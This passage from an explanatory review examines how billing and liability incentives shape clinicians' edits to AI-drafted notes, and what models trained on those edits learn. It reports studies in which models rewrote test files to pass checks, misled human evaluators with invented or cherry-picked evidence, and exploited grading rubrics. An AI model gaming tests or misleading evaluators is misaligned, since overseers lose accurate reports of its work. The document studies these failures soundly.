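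Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured the direction of such errors. They had three general-purpose language models from 2025 summarise hospital records for a colleague or rewrite them for a patient, then checked what happened to phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Of the findings that remained in the new text, the models turned 38% to 45% into definite statements and made only about 1% to 2% more tentative. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty reduced the first figure to between 24% and 40%. The models worked from written records rather than recorded visits, and Irvine used different products, so the percentages may not apply there. If Irvine's scribes made errors in a similar ratio, careful doctors with no fear of lawsuits would still have added more hedges than they removed.

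A comparison of the two scribes at Irvine supports the same conclusion. Among the sections scored for direction, doctors' edits shifted the text towards uncertainty by an average of 0.34 with one vendor's drafts and 0.20 with the other's. Users of both products face the same courts, so a difference in the drafts is a natural explanation. However, the vendors may have served different specialties, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for that.

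Fear of lawsuits explains the pattern across specialties less well. Dermatology had the largest average shift towards uncertainty, at 0.49, followed by rheumatology and neurology. Neurosurgery scored 0.30 and obstetrics and gynaecology 0.15, although patients sue neurosurgeons and obstetricians much more often than dermatologists. Endocrinologists and urologists moved towards certainty on average. Dermatologists often have to wait for a biopsy before they can name a disease, which gives them a medical reason to hedge. The pattern is weak evidence against fear of lawsuits, because a specialty needed only 20 sections to enter the comparison. Lorenc and colleagues also describe fear that spreads by hearsay, which need not follow the number of lawsuits.

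### Liability for a signed draft

The argument that doctors edit AI-drafted notes to protect themselves rests mainly on who is liable for a mistake. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Medical Economics, says that in nearly every scenario the doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is liable for it and the vendor is not. Legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the doctor in charge responsible for errors they could have caught. On that view, a doctor who signs a note electronically confirms having reviewed it and vouches for it. Vendors' contracts typically limit what the company owes if the documentation is wrong.

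*Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a post on the blog of the law journal WJLTA, describes how doctors already had to review and sign their notes under Medicare regulations before AI scribes arrived. Now the doctor is also responsible for sentences that someone else's software wrote, so a doctor who is unsure whether the draft overstates something has a legal reason to soften it.

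That pressure comes more from anticipated lawsuits than from actual ones. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, September 2026) reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, although a doctor and lawyer interviewed for the article warned that unpublished ones may exist. Shryock reports that patients have filed proposed class actions against three Californian health systems, but those concern recording visits without consent, not what the notes contained.

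Liability can change a doctor's edits only if the doctor reads the draft closely. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubted in Shryock's article that anyone stays fully attentive on the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that in a pilot at another institution, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. An overconfident sentence may therefore remain in a signed note because the doctor agreed with it or because the doctor didn't read it closely.

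### What share of the edits incentives explain

These studies don't show what percentage of edits are driven by incentives. The 25 out of 30 is a share of clinicians, not of edits, and a clinician who sometimes edits for billing may do so in one note out of fifty. Some edits were incentive-driven by the clinicians' own account, such as those that added severity details for coding.

When clinicians replaced sentences, they shifted 5.5% of sections towards uncertainty. Defensive hedging in replaced sentences therefore affected at most 5.5% of sections, apart from small edits that the software missed, and the share could be zero if every shift corrected an overconfident draft. This limit excludes the sentences clinicians inserted, which contained another 77,981 hedging terms. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these with the hedges in deleted text, so the effect of editing on hedging in whole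 notes is unknown.

The net movement is no better as an estimate of the effect of incentives. Shifts towards uncertainty exceeded shifts towards certainty by 924 sections, or 1.5% of the total, but billing rules give doctors a reason to remove "likely", and liability gives them a reason to add it. If both incentives were strong, their effects could largely cancel out in the totals even though they had changed thousands of sentences.

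Comparing more drafts with their signed notes would not show why doctors make these edits. Suppose a draft says "disc herniation" and the signed version says "likely a disc herniation". The doctor may have said "likely" during the visit, so the edit restores a word the scribe dropped. Or the doctor may have told the patient the diagnosis without a hedge and added one later out of concern about a lawsuit. Both explanations fit the same pair of notes. A recording of the visit would show whether the doctor said "likely", but its absence would not prove a legal motive, because doctors may speak loosely to a patient and reconsider when they edit the note. Separating the motives would take an experiment that varies the legal or financial stakes while the patient's case stays the same.

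The influence of billing is even harder to bound, because it would most likely show up as added details, such as a condition's severity, a rejected option or the number of weeks of physical therapy. Clinicians inserted 165,939 sentences, and nobody has sorted them by purpose. Many would serve several purposes at once. A 2026 article from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) quotes a remark that chart notes "serve many masters", with billing and legal defence listed first. A scheme that assigns one intent to each edit, such as that of Jeong and colleagues, could not separate those purposes.

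## Training a note-writing model on clinicians' edits

A developer can train a model on clinicians' edits without knowing why anyone made them. The developer needs only the model's input (such as a visit transcript), its draft and the text the clinician signed. As Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, the developer can use these to train the model to imitate the signed text, to prefer it to the draft, or to keep the amount of editing low. Work on clinical notes has mostly used imitation and preference.

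### Imitating the signed note

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that the signed notes become as probable as possible. For n notes, the quantity to maximise is

(1/n) × Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input for note i, y′ᵢ is the signed text, and π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that text given that input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log probability of a note is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The formula does not include the draft, so the model learns from every token in the signed note, whether the clinician typed it or left it in from the draft.

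Suppose the model is writing the neuropathy note from the first section and has just written "neuropathy". It gives "due" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "likely" 0.1. The signed note has "likely", so this word adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. Training therefore raises the probability of "likely" after similar inputs. If 60% of the signed notes with such inputs say "likely", the loss is lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 0.6. The model has then learned how often clinicians hedge here, which may differ from how often the evidence justifies hedging.

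### Preferring the signed note to the draft

Imitation has a known drawback, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate with a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, trains on preference pairs instead. For one pair, the loss is

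−log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

- x is the input, as before.
- y_w is the preferred text (the "winner"), here the signed note.
- y_l is the other text (the "loser"), here the AI draft.
- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers.
- π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training.
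- β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. A higher β holds it closer.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from the older method of training with a reward model. That method assumes that the probability of preferring one text to another is σ of the difference between their hidden scores (the Bradley–Terry model), and it trains a model to score well while staying close to the reference. The best such model gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), where r is the text's score. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the score, which equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the input. That term cancels when one compares two texts for the same input, so a developer can skip the separate reward model. This makes training simpler and more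 stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

In the neuropathy edit, the signed note and the draft are identical up to the changed word, so everything before it cancels in the formula. The words after it matter a little, because the model computes their probabilities in a slightly different context, but their effect is left out here. Before training, the model and the reference are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of "likely" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of "due" from 0.8 to 0.6, the two logarithms become 1.10 and −0.29, which differ by 1.39. With β at 0.5, σ(0.69) is about 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

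The first section described two doctors who make this edit, one because a B12 result is pending and the other in case of a lawsuit. If their inputs and drafts are the same, they supply the same x, y_w and y_l, so the loss and the resulting change to the model are also the same. Supervised fine-tuning treats them identically too. Zhou and colleagues found at Irvine that clinicians also remove hedges, and those pairs push the model the other way, whatever the reason for the edit.

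A clinician's motive for an edit can affect what the model learns only if the input contains some sign of that motive. If clinicians hedge more in notes about patients who mention a lawyer, and the transcript records the remark, the model could learn to do the same, even though no one has labelled the motive.

The hidden score in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to approval in the first section's simple model, which is quality plus w times what the institution rewards. In that section's invented example, at w = 0.5 the padded note scores 9.5 and the short note 9, so experts would choose the padded note in σ(0.5), or about 62%, of comparisons. DPO can recover the gap of 0.5 from those choices, but it would recover the same gap if the institution's rewards had no influence and the padded note were slightly better for the reader.

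### What counts as the best text

Misra and colleagues prove how well these methods work under stated assumptions, which are more revealing here than the proofs. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. They also assume that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse. A "better" text is one that is more probable under an ideal model, meaning a model that stays near the reference while producing text that needs little editing.

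This definition seems fair for someone tidying up an email, but a clinician's stake in a note includes getting paid and not getting sued. Clinicians will edit a note that lacks the details an insurer wants, which makes it a worse note by this definition.

Their experiments compare the methods on summaries and emails, with an AI model playing the user. One simulated user corrected every departure from a hidden list of preferences, while another corrected only some. On summaries, training by imitation on the thorough user's edits cut later editing from 0.95 to 0.54, measured relative to the length of the draft. With the partial user's edits, imitation barely helped (0.94 to 0.93), and DPO did better (0.83). A busy clinician probably resembles the partial user, which is a reason to prefer DPO. But on the thorough user's summaries, DPO increased later editing to 1.08, so neither method is a safe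 choice for both kinds of user. The comparison concerns how completely people edit, and both methods move the model in whatever direction the edits go.

### From 215 notes to 30,000 visits

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes an early attempt to train a model on clinicians' edits. The data came from the scribe company Abridge, whose users had corrected AI summaries of recorded visits during their normal work. The full dataset had 215 notes from 10 physicians, but the training set had only 70 notes from seven of them, split into 1,279 short passages.

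Yao and colleagues matched each draft with its edited version word by word, then trained the model to give higher probability to words the editor had kept or added and lower probability to words the editor had removed. They compared this method with others on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, scoring each by how closely the new summaries overlapped with clinicians' edited ones. Their method scored 0.394, imitation 0.381 and DPO between 0.372 and 0.379, depending on β. They think DPO did poorly because it penalises the whole draft, although clinicians had changed only about 6% of the tokens.

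This method shows more exactly which words an expert changed, but not why. Yao and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that they do not know whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and an edit made for an insurer is arguably neither. Their evaluation also assumes that users will be happier the more closely the model's output resembles their edits, so a model that had learned a billing habit from those edits would score better for it.

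Later work used larger models and more stages of training. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, first on an AI teacher's notes and then on physicians' preferences. In a blinded comparison, 90.4% of physicians' ratings of its notes were "acceptable" or better.

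Wang and colleagues had to choose a standard for notes even though they did not train on edits. The reference notes in their public dataset varied so much in format, style and quality that the team replaced them with new ones, which Google's Gemini wrote in a format that a panel of internal medicine physicians considered best practice. This removes differences between individual doctors, but it also puts into every example whatever the panel members shared, including ideas about what a complete note needs.

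Since 2023 the collections have grown, and small models can now process a long hospital record before generating a note. Researchers have also become more cautious about the edits. Yao and colleagues treated every edit as a correct answer, while Jeong and colleagues ask which edits a model should learn from.

### Real edits and simulated edits

Jeong and colleagues used real edits only to find out what clinicians change. They examined just the assessment and plan section of notes from 30,000 visits between 2023 and 2026, at several US institutions and across more than 50 specialties.

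The estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain something the model's input does not support is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 encounters and confirmed 16 (80%). Multiplying 57% by 80% gives 45.6%. With only 20 encounters checked, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any notes the tagger missed.

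Even a third would be a serious problem for training. If a doctor adds a blood result that arrived after the visit, a model trained to reproduce the signed note from the transcript learns to write blood results that aren't in the transcript.

Jeong and colleagues derived the taxonomy described in the first section (clinical or not, grounded or not, general or personal) from the real edits. They divide clinical edits into five types:

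- correcting a factual error
- adding something the draft omitted
- cutting what is not essential
- making a statement more specific
- changing how certain it sounds

No public collection of clinicians' edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues used only simulated edits for training, based on 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public dataset of hospital records. Three small open models, Gemma (4 billion parameters), Qwen (7 billion) and Llama (8 billion), read the notes from each hospital stay and drafted the part of the discharge summary that recounts it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts in two steps. It first changed the clinical content to match the summary a doctor had written for that patient, then changed the layout and abbreviations to match that doctor's style. Some records were too long for a model to read, which left between 3,302 and 4,775 training examples per model.

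The dataset is therefore semi-synthetic. The added facts come from real doctors, but those doctors never saw the drafts. A doctor writing a summary from scratch may well include different things than when correcting a draft at the end of a shift. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience judged 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable, although they were told that a reasonable edit need not be one they would make themselves. Changes in certainty made up only 1.0% to 1.3% of the simulated operations, so the experiment provides only weak evidence about hedging.

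### Two filters and their results

Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 tag each edit on the three axes. They then built two filtered training sets by undoing certain edits and leaving the rest of each note unchanged. The "grounded" filter undoes clinical edits that the patient's earlier notes do not support. The stricter "grounded and global" filter also undoes edits tagged as personal.

The researchers first trained each model on all the edits, using supervised fine-tuning without DPO. The table compares each model before and after this training. The overlap score measures how closely the medical terms in the model's summaries match those in the doctors' own summaries, from which the researchers had removed unsupported claims. The accuracy score measures, from 1 to 5, how well the earlier notes support the model's summary.

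| Model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models wrote summaries that looked more like a doctor's but were less faithful to the record. Training on the doctors' original summaries also made the models less faithful, so simulation alone does not explain the drop in faithfulness.

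The grounded filter removed most of the damage to accuracy with little loss of overlap. Qwen's accuracy returned to 3.32 while its overlap stayed at 0.371, and Gemma's accuracy rose to 3.16, well above where it started. Llama also kept most of its gains with little loss of accuracy. In a further test on Qwen, Jeong and colleagues undid 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the unsupported edits. Accuracy rose at every step, while overlap hardly changed. The unsupported edits therefore caused most of the loss of accuracy and added almost nothing to overlap.

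The stricter filter gave Qwen and Llama their best faithfulness scores, but their summaries matched the doctors' less closely than with the grounded filter alone. Some of the edits tagged as personal were therefore probably useful.

Nurse practitioners also compared each trained model's summaries of 10 admissions with the untrained model's, judging only which summary the record better supported.

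| Training set | Better than untrained | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Grounded and global | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten admissions are enough to support the finding that unfiltered training does harm, which the automatic scores also show, but too few to rank the two filters.

The filters' reliability depends on the tagger. It agreed with experts about whether an edit was clinical on 18 of 24 edits (75%), and about whether the record supported the edit on 75% to 80%. On whether an edit was general or personal, it agreed with them on 13 of 25 (52%), about what random guessing would give on a two-way choice, though the experts often disagreed with each other on that question too. When Jeong and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 for tagging and filtering, the grounded filter still helped but restored less of the lost accuracy.

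### What can pass both filters

The taxonomy was built to keep a model from learning to invent facts, and it does this well, but it does not sort edits by motive. No study has tested how these filters handle billing-driven edits, so the argument that follows is an inference from how the filters work.

Suppose a draft says that a patient has heart failure, and the doctor changes this to "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" because the hospital's coders have asked for that wording, which brings a higher payment. The heart scan in the record confirms that the patient has this condition, but the shorter phrase would have been enough for the next doctor, who could easily open the scan report. The edit is incentive-driven by the definition in the first section.

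The grounded filter keeps the added severity because the record supports it. The next filter checks for general edits, which GPT-5.5's instructions define as those most clinicians would make from the same draft and record, "driven by reasons that are likely to be shared across different clinicians". A payment rule is such a reason. If most doctors in the hospital add the severity, the edit counts as general and passes both filters.

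The tagger also has to describe the clinician's intent for each edit, but it infers that intent from the text and the record, and the coders' request appears in neither. The four sample intents in its instructions are all about accuracy, completeness or what belongs in a summary. One describes a clinician who replaces an imprecise diagnosis with the specific one established during the stay, a description that would fit the heart failure edit exactly.

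Edits of this kind could be common, since making a statement more specific accounted for about a quarter of the simulated edit operations (23.7% to 27.1%). Many of those edits must have been medically sound, and nobody knows what share were influenced by payment. The simulation could also reproduce the original doctors' incentives, because GPT-5.5 copied specific details from summaries those doctors wrote under a hospital's payment rules.

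The filters would catch some incentive-driven edits. If a doctor records an examination that nobody performed, or a diagnosis that nothing in the chart supports, the grounded filter should undo the edit. That covers the most harmful cases, including outright upcoding. The filters would still miss true text that was added because somebody pays for it.

True statements about severity are often harmless, but a model that has learned to add them wherever the record allows will do so for every patient, including those whose insurers pay nothing extra. The added text also takes up the reader's time. Even with filtering, Qwen's summaries grew from an average of 109 words before training to 220 after training on grounded edits, although some of the additions were facts the first drafts should have included.

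The stricter filter could also mishandle hedging, because the guide for the expert annotators mentions hedging language as a possible personal preference. A reviewer who follows the guide might label a doctor's change from "due to" to "likely due to" as personal, and the filter would then restore "due to". This removes the effect of an incentive if the doctor added "likely" only in case of a lawsuit, but it restores an overconfident claim if the B12 result was still pending.

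A more accurate tagger would not help with the heart failure edit. The edit is both grounded and general, so a perfect tagger would keep it every time, while the present one, at 52% agreement, might sometimes undo it by mistake.

### Why more clinicians do not help

Differences in style tend to cancel out over many notes, but shared incentives do not, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each clinician adds some number of severity details per note beyond what the reader needs, and write clinician i's number as

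s + uᵢ

where s is a shift that payment causes in everyone and uᵢ is the clinician's own style, which may be positive or negative. Let the uᵢ be independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and let s be 0.3. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity.

The shared shift of 0.3 is hard to see in one clinician's edits because differences in style, with a standard deviation of 1, are more than three times as large. Averaging over n clinicians reduces that standard deviation to 1/√n but leaves the shift unchanged. With 200 clinicians, the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the shift is more than four times the remaining noise. With 20,000 clinicians, the noise falls to 0.007, which makes the estimate more precise, but it is still off by 0.3.

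Filtering for generality has a similar effect to averaging. It removes edits that only some clinicians would make, which would largely have cancelled out anyway, and keeps those that nearly everyone makes.

The way a model chooses its words can amplify a shift that clinicians share. Misra et al. and Jeong et al. both had their models always write the most probable next token. Suppose 45% of clinicians would add a certain phrase for the reader's sake, and payment raises this to 55%. A model that has learned these proportions exactly and always picks the likelier option would go from never writing the phrase to always writing it. This can happen even when the model is trained only to imitate its examples.

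In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Altitude, address a similar problem in treatment advice. They propose a way to learn from cases in which clinicians overrule an AI system's recommendation. In their example, the system advises a family doctor to start a patient with heart failure on a recommended drug, but the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. When insurers pay for each service, the referral brings in billable visits and reduces the doctor's perceived liability, whereas payment for results favours starting the drug. They write that existing preference training treats choices as depending only on how good the options are.

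Their proposal gives more weight to clinicians whom the system judges more capable. They warn that if those clinicians share a bias, the weighting amplifies it instead of averaging it out, which they call amplification bias. The paper sets out a framework and reports no results, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

Singh and colleagues also make the payment contract an input to the reward model, which represents incentives more fully than the other studies do. But they define the right action as one that takes account of the contract, so their model would learn to follow the payment rules rather than set them aside. They add that clinicians rarely vary their practice according to each patient's insurance, because the contract affects them through the organisation's routines. The contract's influence would therefore look much the same in every edit from a single organisation,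 and a model would have no edits without that influence to compare them with.

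## Models optimised for a flawed measure of quality

A model trained to imitate signed notes adds severity details about as often as the doctors who signed them, as long as it samples its words instead of always picking the most likely one. A model optimised for approval isn't held to that rate. The developer scores many outputs and moves the model towards the highest-scoring ones, which may contain more severity detail than doctors usually write.

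### Picking the best of 16 drafts

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and a scorer picks one. Suppose the scorer predicts doctors' approval perfectly, and approval follows the simple model from the first section with w at 0.5:

approval = quality + 0.5 × documented severity

If quality and severity vary independently between drafts, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then approval has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has an average approval of about 1.97.

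Quality contributes 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in approval, so on average it accounts for 80% of the winner's approval, or 1.58. The remaining 0.39 is half the winner's severity, which is therefore 0.79. Scoring on quality alone would have produced a winner with a quality of 1.77. The distortion therefore lowers quality by 0.19 standard deviations and raises severity by 0.79, an increase no one requested. The developer would probably still be pleased, because the notes did get better.

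| Drafts to choose from | Quality, distorted scorer | Quality, undistorted scorer | Severity, distorted scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 1.12 |

Suppose doctors choose between two drafts at a time. A model that imitates the drafts they chose will write notes with severity 0.25 above the starting point. If the developer instead uses the same choices to train a scorer, and then picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, severity rises by 0.79, about three times as much.

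Training a model against the scorer can have a larger effect. In the formula behind DPO, a low β lets the model move far from its starting point. Under this formula, training raises average quality by 1/β and average severity by 0.5/β in this example. At β = 0.5, quality rises by 2 and severity by 1, and halving β doubles both increases.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait of a text. Under best-of-N selection, the average level of a trait changes by

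N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's own drafts that score no higher than the draft in question. The covariance is positive if drafts with more of the trait tend to rank higher. For severity in the example above, the formula again gives 0.79. When a developer trains against a reward model and applies only light pressure, the trait grows if it covaries positively with the score among the drafts the model already writes.

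The condition suggests that, among incentive-driven text, optimisation should favour true but mildly useless additions over text that doctors dislike. If a model never mentions severity, or always does, selection has no variation to act on. Severity also doesn't grow if it harms the notes enough to cancel its reward. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 between quality and severity would bring severity's covariance with approval to zero, so picking the best of 16 would leave severity unchanged.

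Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, which caused models' behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from a rater's state at the time of rating. Neither paper deals with raters who have money or a licence at stake.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

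In the best-of-16 example, quality still rises. Specification gaming, introduced in the first section, covers worse cases. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework to earn the reward for doing well. The raters in the experiments on this problem had no professional stake in the text, so the results apply to billing and liability only by analogy.

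Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer optimises harder. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

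- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, receives a score for each and is trained to produce more like those that scored well. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, beyond which further selection makes the outputs worse.

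The best-of-16 example cannot produce that fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality keeps rising by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy (80% in the example). They think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

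Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. This is consistent with the earlier argument that adding clinicians does not remove a shared incentive. More data only helps the reward model predict its raters' judgements. It does not correct those judgements if the raters approve of something other than quality. An incentive that doctors share would be an example of this problem. Gao and colleagues' set-up leaves the problem out, as they acknowledge, because their gold model defines quality.

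Skipping the reward model does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that methods such as DPO follow the same type of curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students had ten minutes to judge each program. Optimisation barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved the outputs more often. The table shows the rise in approval and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

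| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The optimised models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and their faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When the researchers optimised for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

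The evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one, so their pay encouraged accuracy. Their errors probably came from lack of time, which doctors also face when they sign drafts at the end of a clinic. The study is therefore a better analogy for inattentive approval than for corrections influenced by billing or fear of lawsuits.

### Imitation and optimisation on the same flaw

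*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer as code, which a test file checked. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by rewriting the files so that the test passed. The researchers collected about 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed. About 1.2% of the examples they kept were cheats.

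After imitating these examples, the models almost never cheated. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the test. Several models began to cheat within 100 training steps, and two (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems. A developer who checked the models only after the imitation stage would have found almost no cheating.

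The effect depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Of eight models given reinforcement learning without the examples, only two learned to cheat. In a further test with 2,000 examples, cheating started earlier when a larger share of them were cheats.

Khalifa and colleagues followed a common practice by keeping every example that passed, which let the cheats through. A developer who trains only on notes that doctors signed, or on notes behind claims that insurers paid, would have a filter with the same weakness. The percentages do not apply to these notes, though, because a sentence written for an insurer may be true, whereas rewriting a test is cheating.

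### Scoring rules as rewards

Developers can test code automatically, but they usually can't test medical answers that way. So they also train models using rubrics, which are written scoring rules that an AI grader applies. The reward is normally the share of available points that an output earns.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when points are added up, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. Suppose a rubric for a visit note gives 5 points for the correct drug dose and 2 points for each of five routine items. A note with the wrong dose and all five routine items scores 10 out of 15, while a note with the right dose and two routine items scores 9.

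*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied such rewards in medicine and science. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and separated the grader's mistakes from flaws in the rubric.

The grader's mistakes had a large effect when the grader was weak. The researchers used three stronger models to check whether the model deserved the credit it had newly received on individual criteria. In medicine, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

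Using a stronger grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also scored the trained model's answers relative to the original model's on a seven-point scale.

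| Aspect | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' structure explains the decline. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or subtly false. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model per configuration, so a different balance of points might not have prevented the decline.

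The resemblance to the 1997 billing guidelines, which also gave credit for items present in the text, is hard to miss.

Still, the study does not test professional incentives. Its training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that software generated from reference answers. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, a separate benchmark that the researchers used only as a check. There, too, 76% of the points rewarded the presence of something in the answer. Some of those criteria could reflect the physicians' legal caution, such as any that reward a warning to see a doctor, but nobody has sorted them by motive. A model can satisfy such a criterion with a standard disclaimer whether or not the patient needs one.

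*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest medical parallel to upcoding, although no payment was involved. Some models learned to add rare diseases to every case because doing so sometimes earned points. Others gave diagnoses so vague that the grader matched them to many diseases. The researchers penalised both. An organisation that earns more for each recorded diagnosis has a similar reason to list extra ones, but the models were responding to a flaw in the scoring rather than copying a habit they had been taught by clinicians.

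Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give an AI grader known biases and observe when the model in training begins to exploit them. The same design could also be used with a grader biased towards documented severity.

Other work tries to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by grading each answer with both the training grader and a stronger one from a different model family. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the dropout method randomly omits some criteria at each training step, whereas RubricArmor repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Comparing graders can reveal unearned credit, but it would not reveal a criterion that an expert included for billing reasons, since a stronger grader would apply that criterion more faithfully.

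### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of people. It estimated how much care a patient needed from a flawed measure, the predicted cost of that patient's care.

Cost and need differ most for people who have trouble getting care. Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than their health needs warranted. At any score, they were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

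The algorithm predicted cost, which was the wrong quantity, so predicting it more accurately would not have solved this problem. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to professional incentives, because spending records come from the payment system. But no expert was correcting the algorithm's output, and the bias came from unequal access to care, not from anyone's wish to bill more or avoid a lawsuit. The case also did not involve the repeated optimisation that amplified severity in the best-of-16 example.

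### Spread to other tasks

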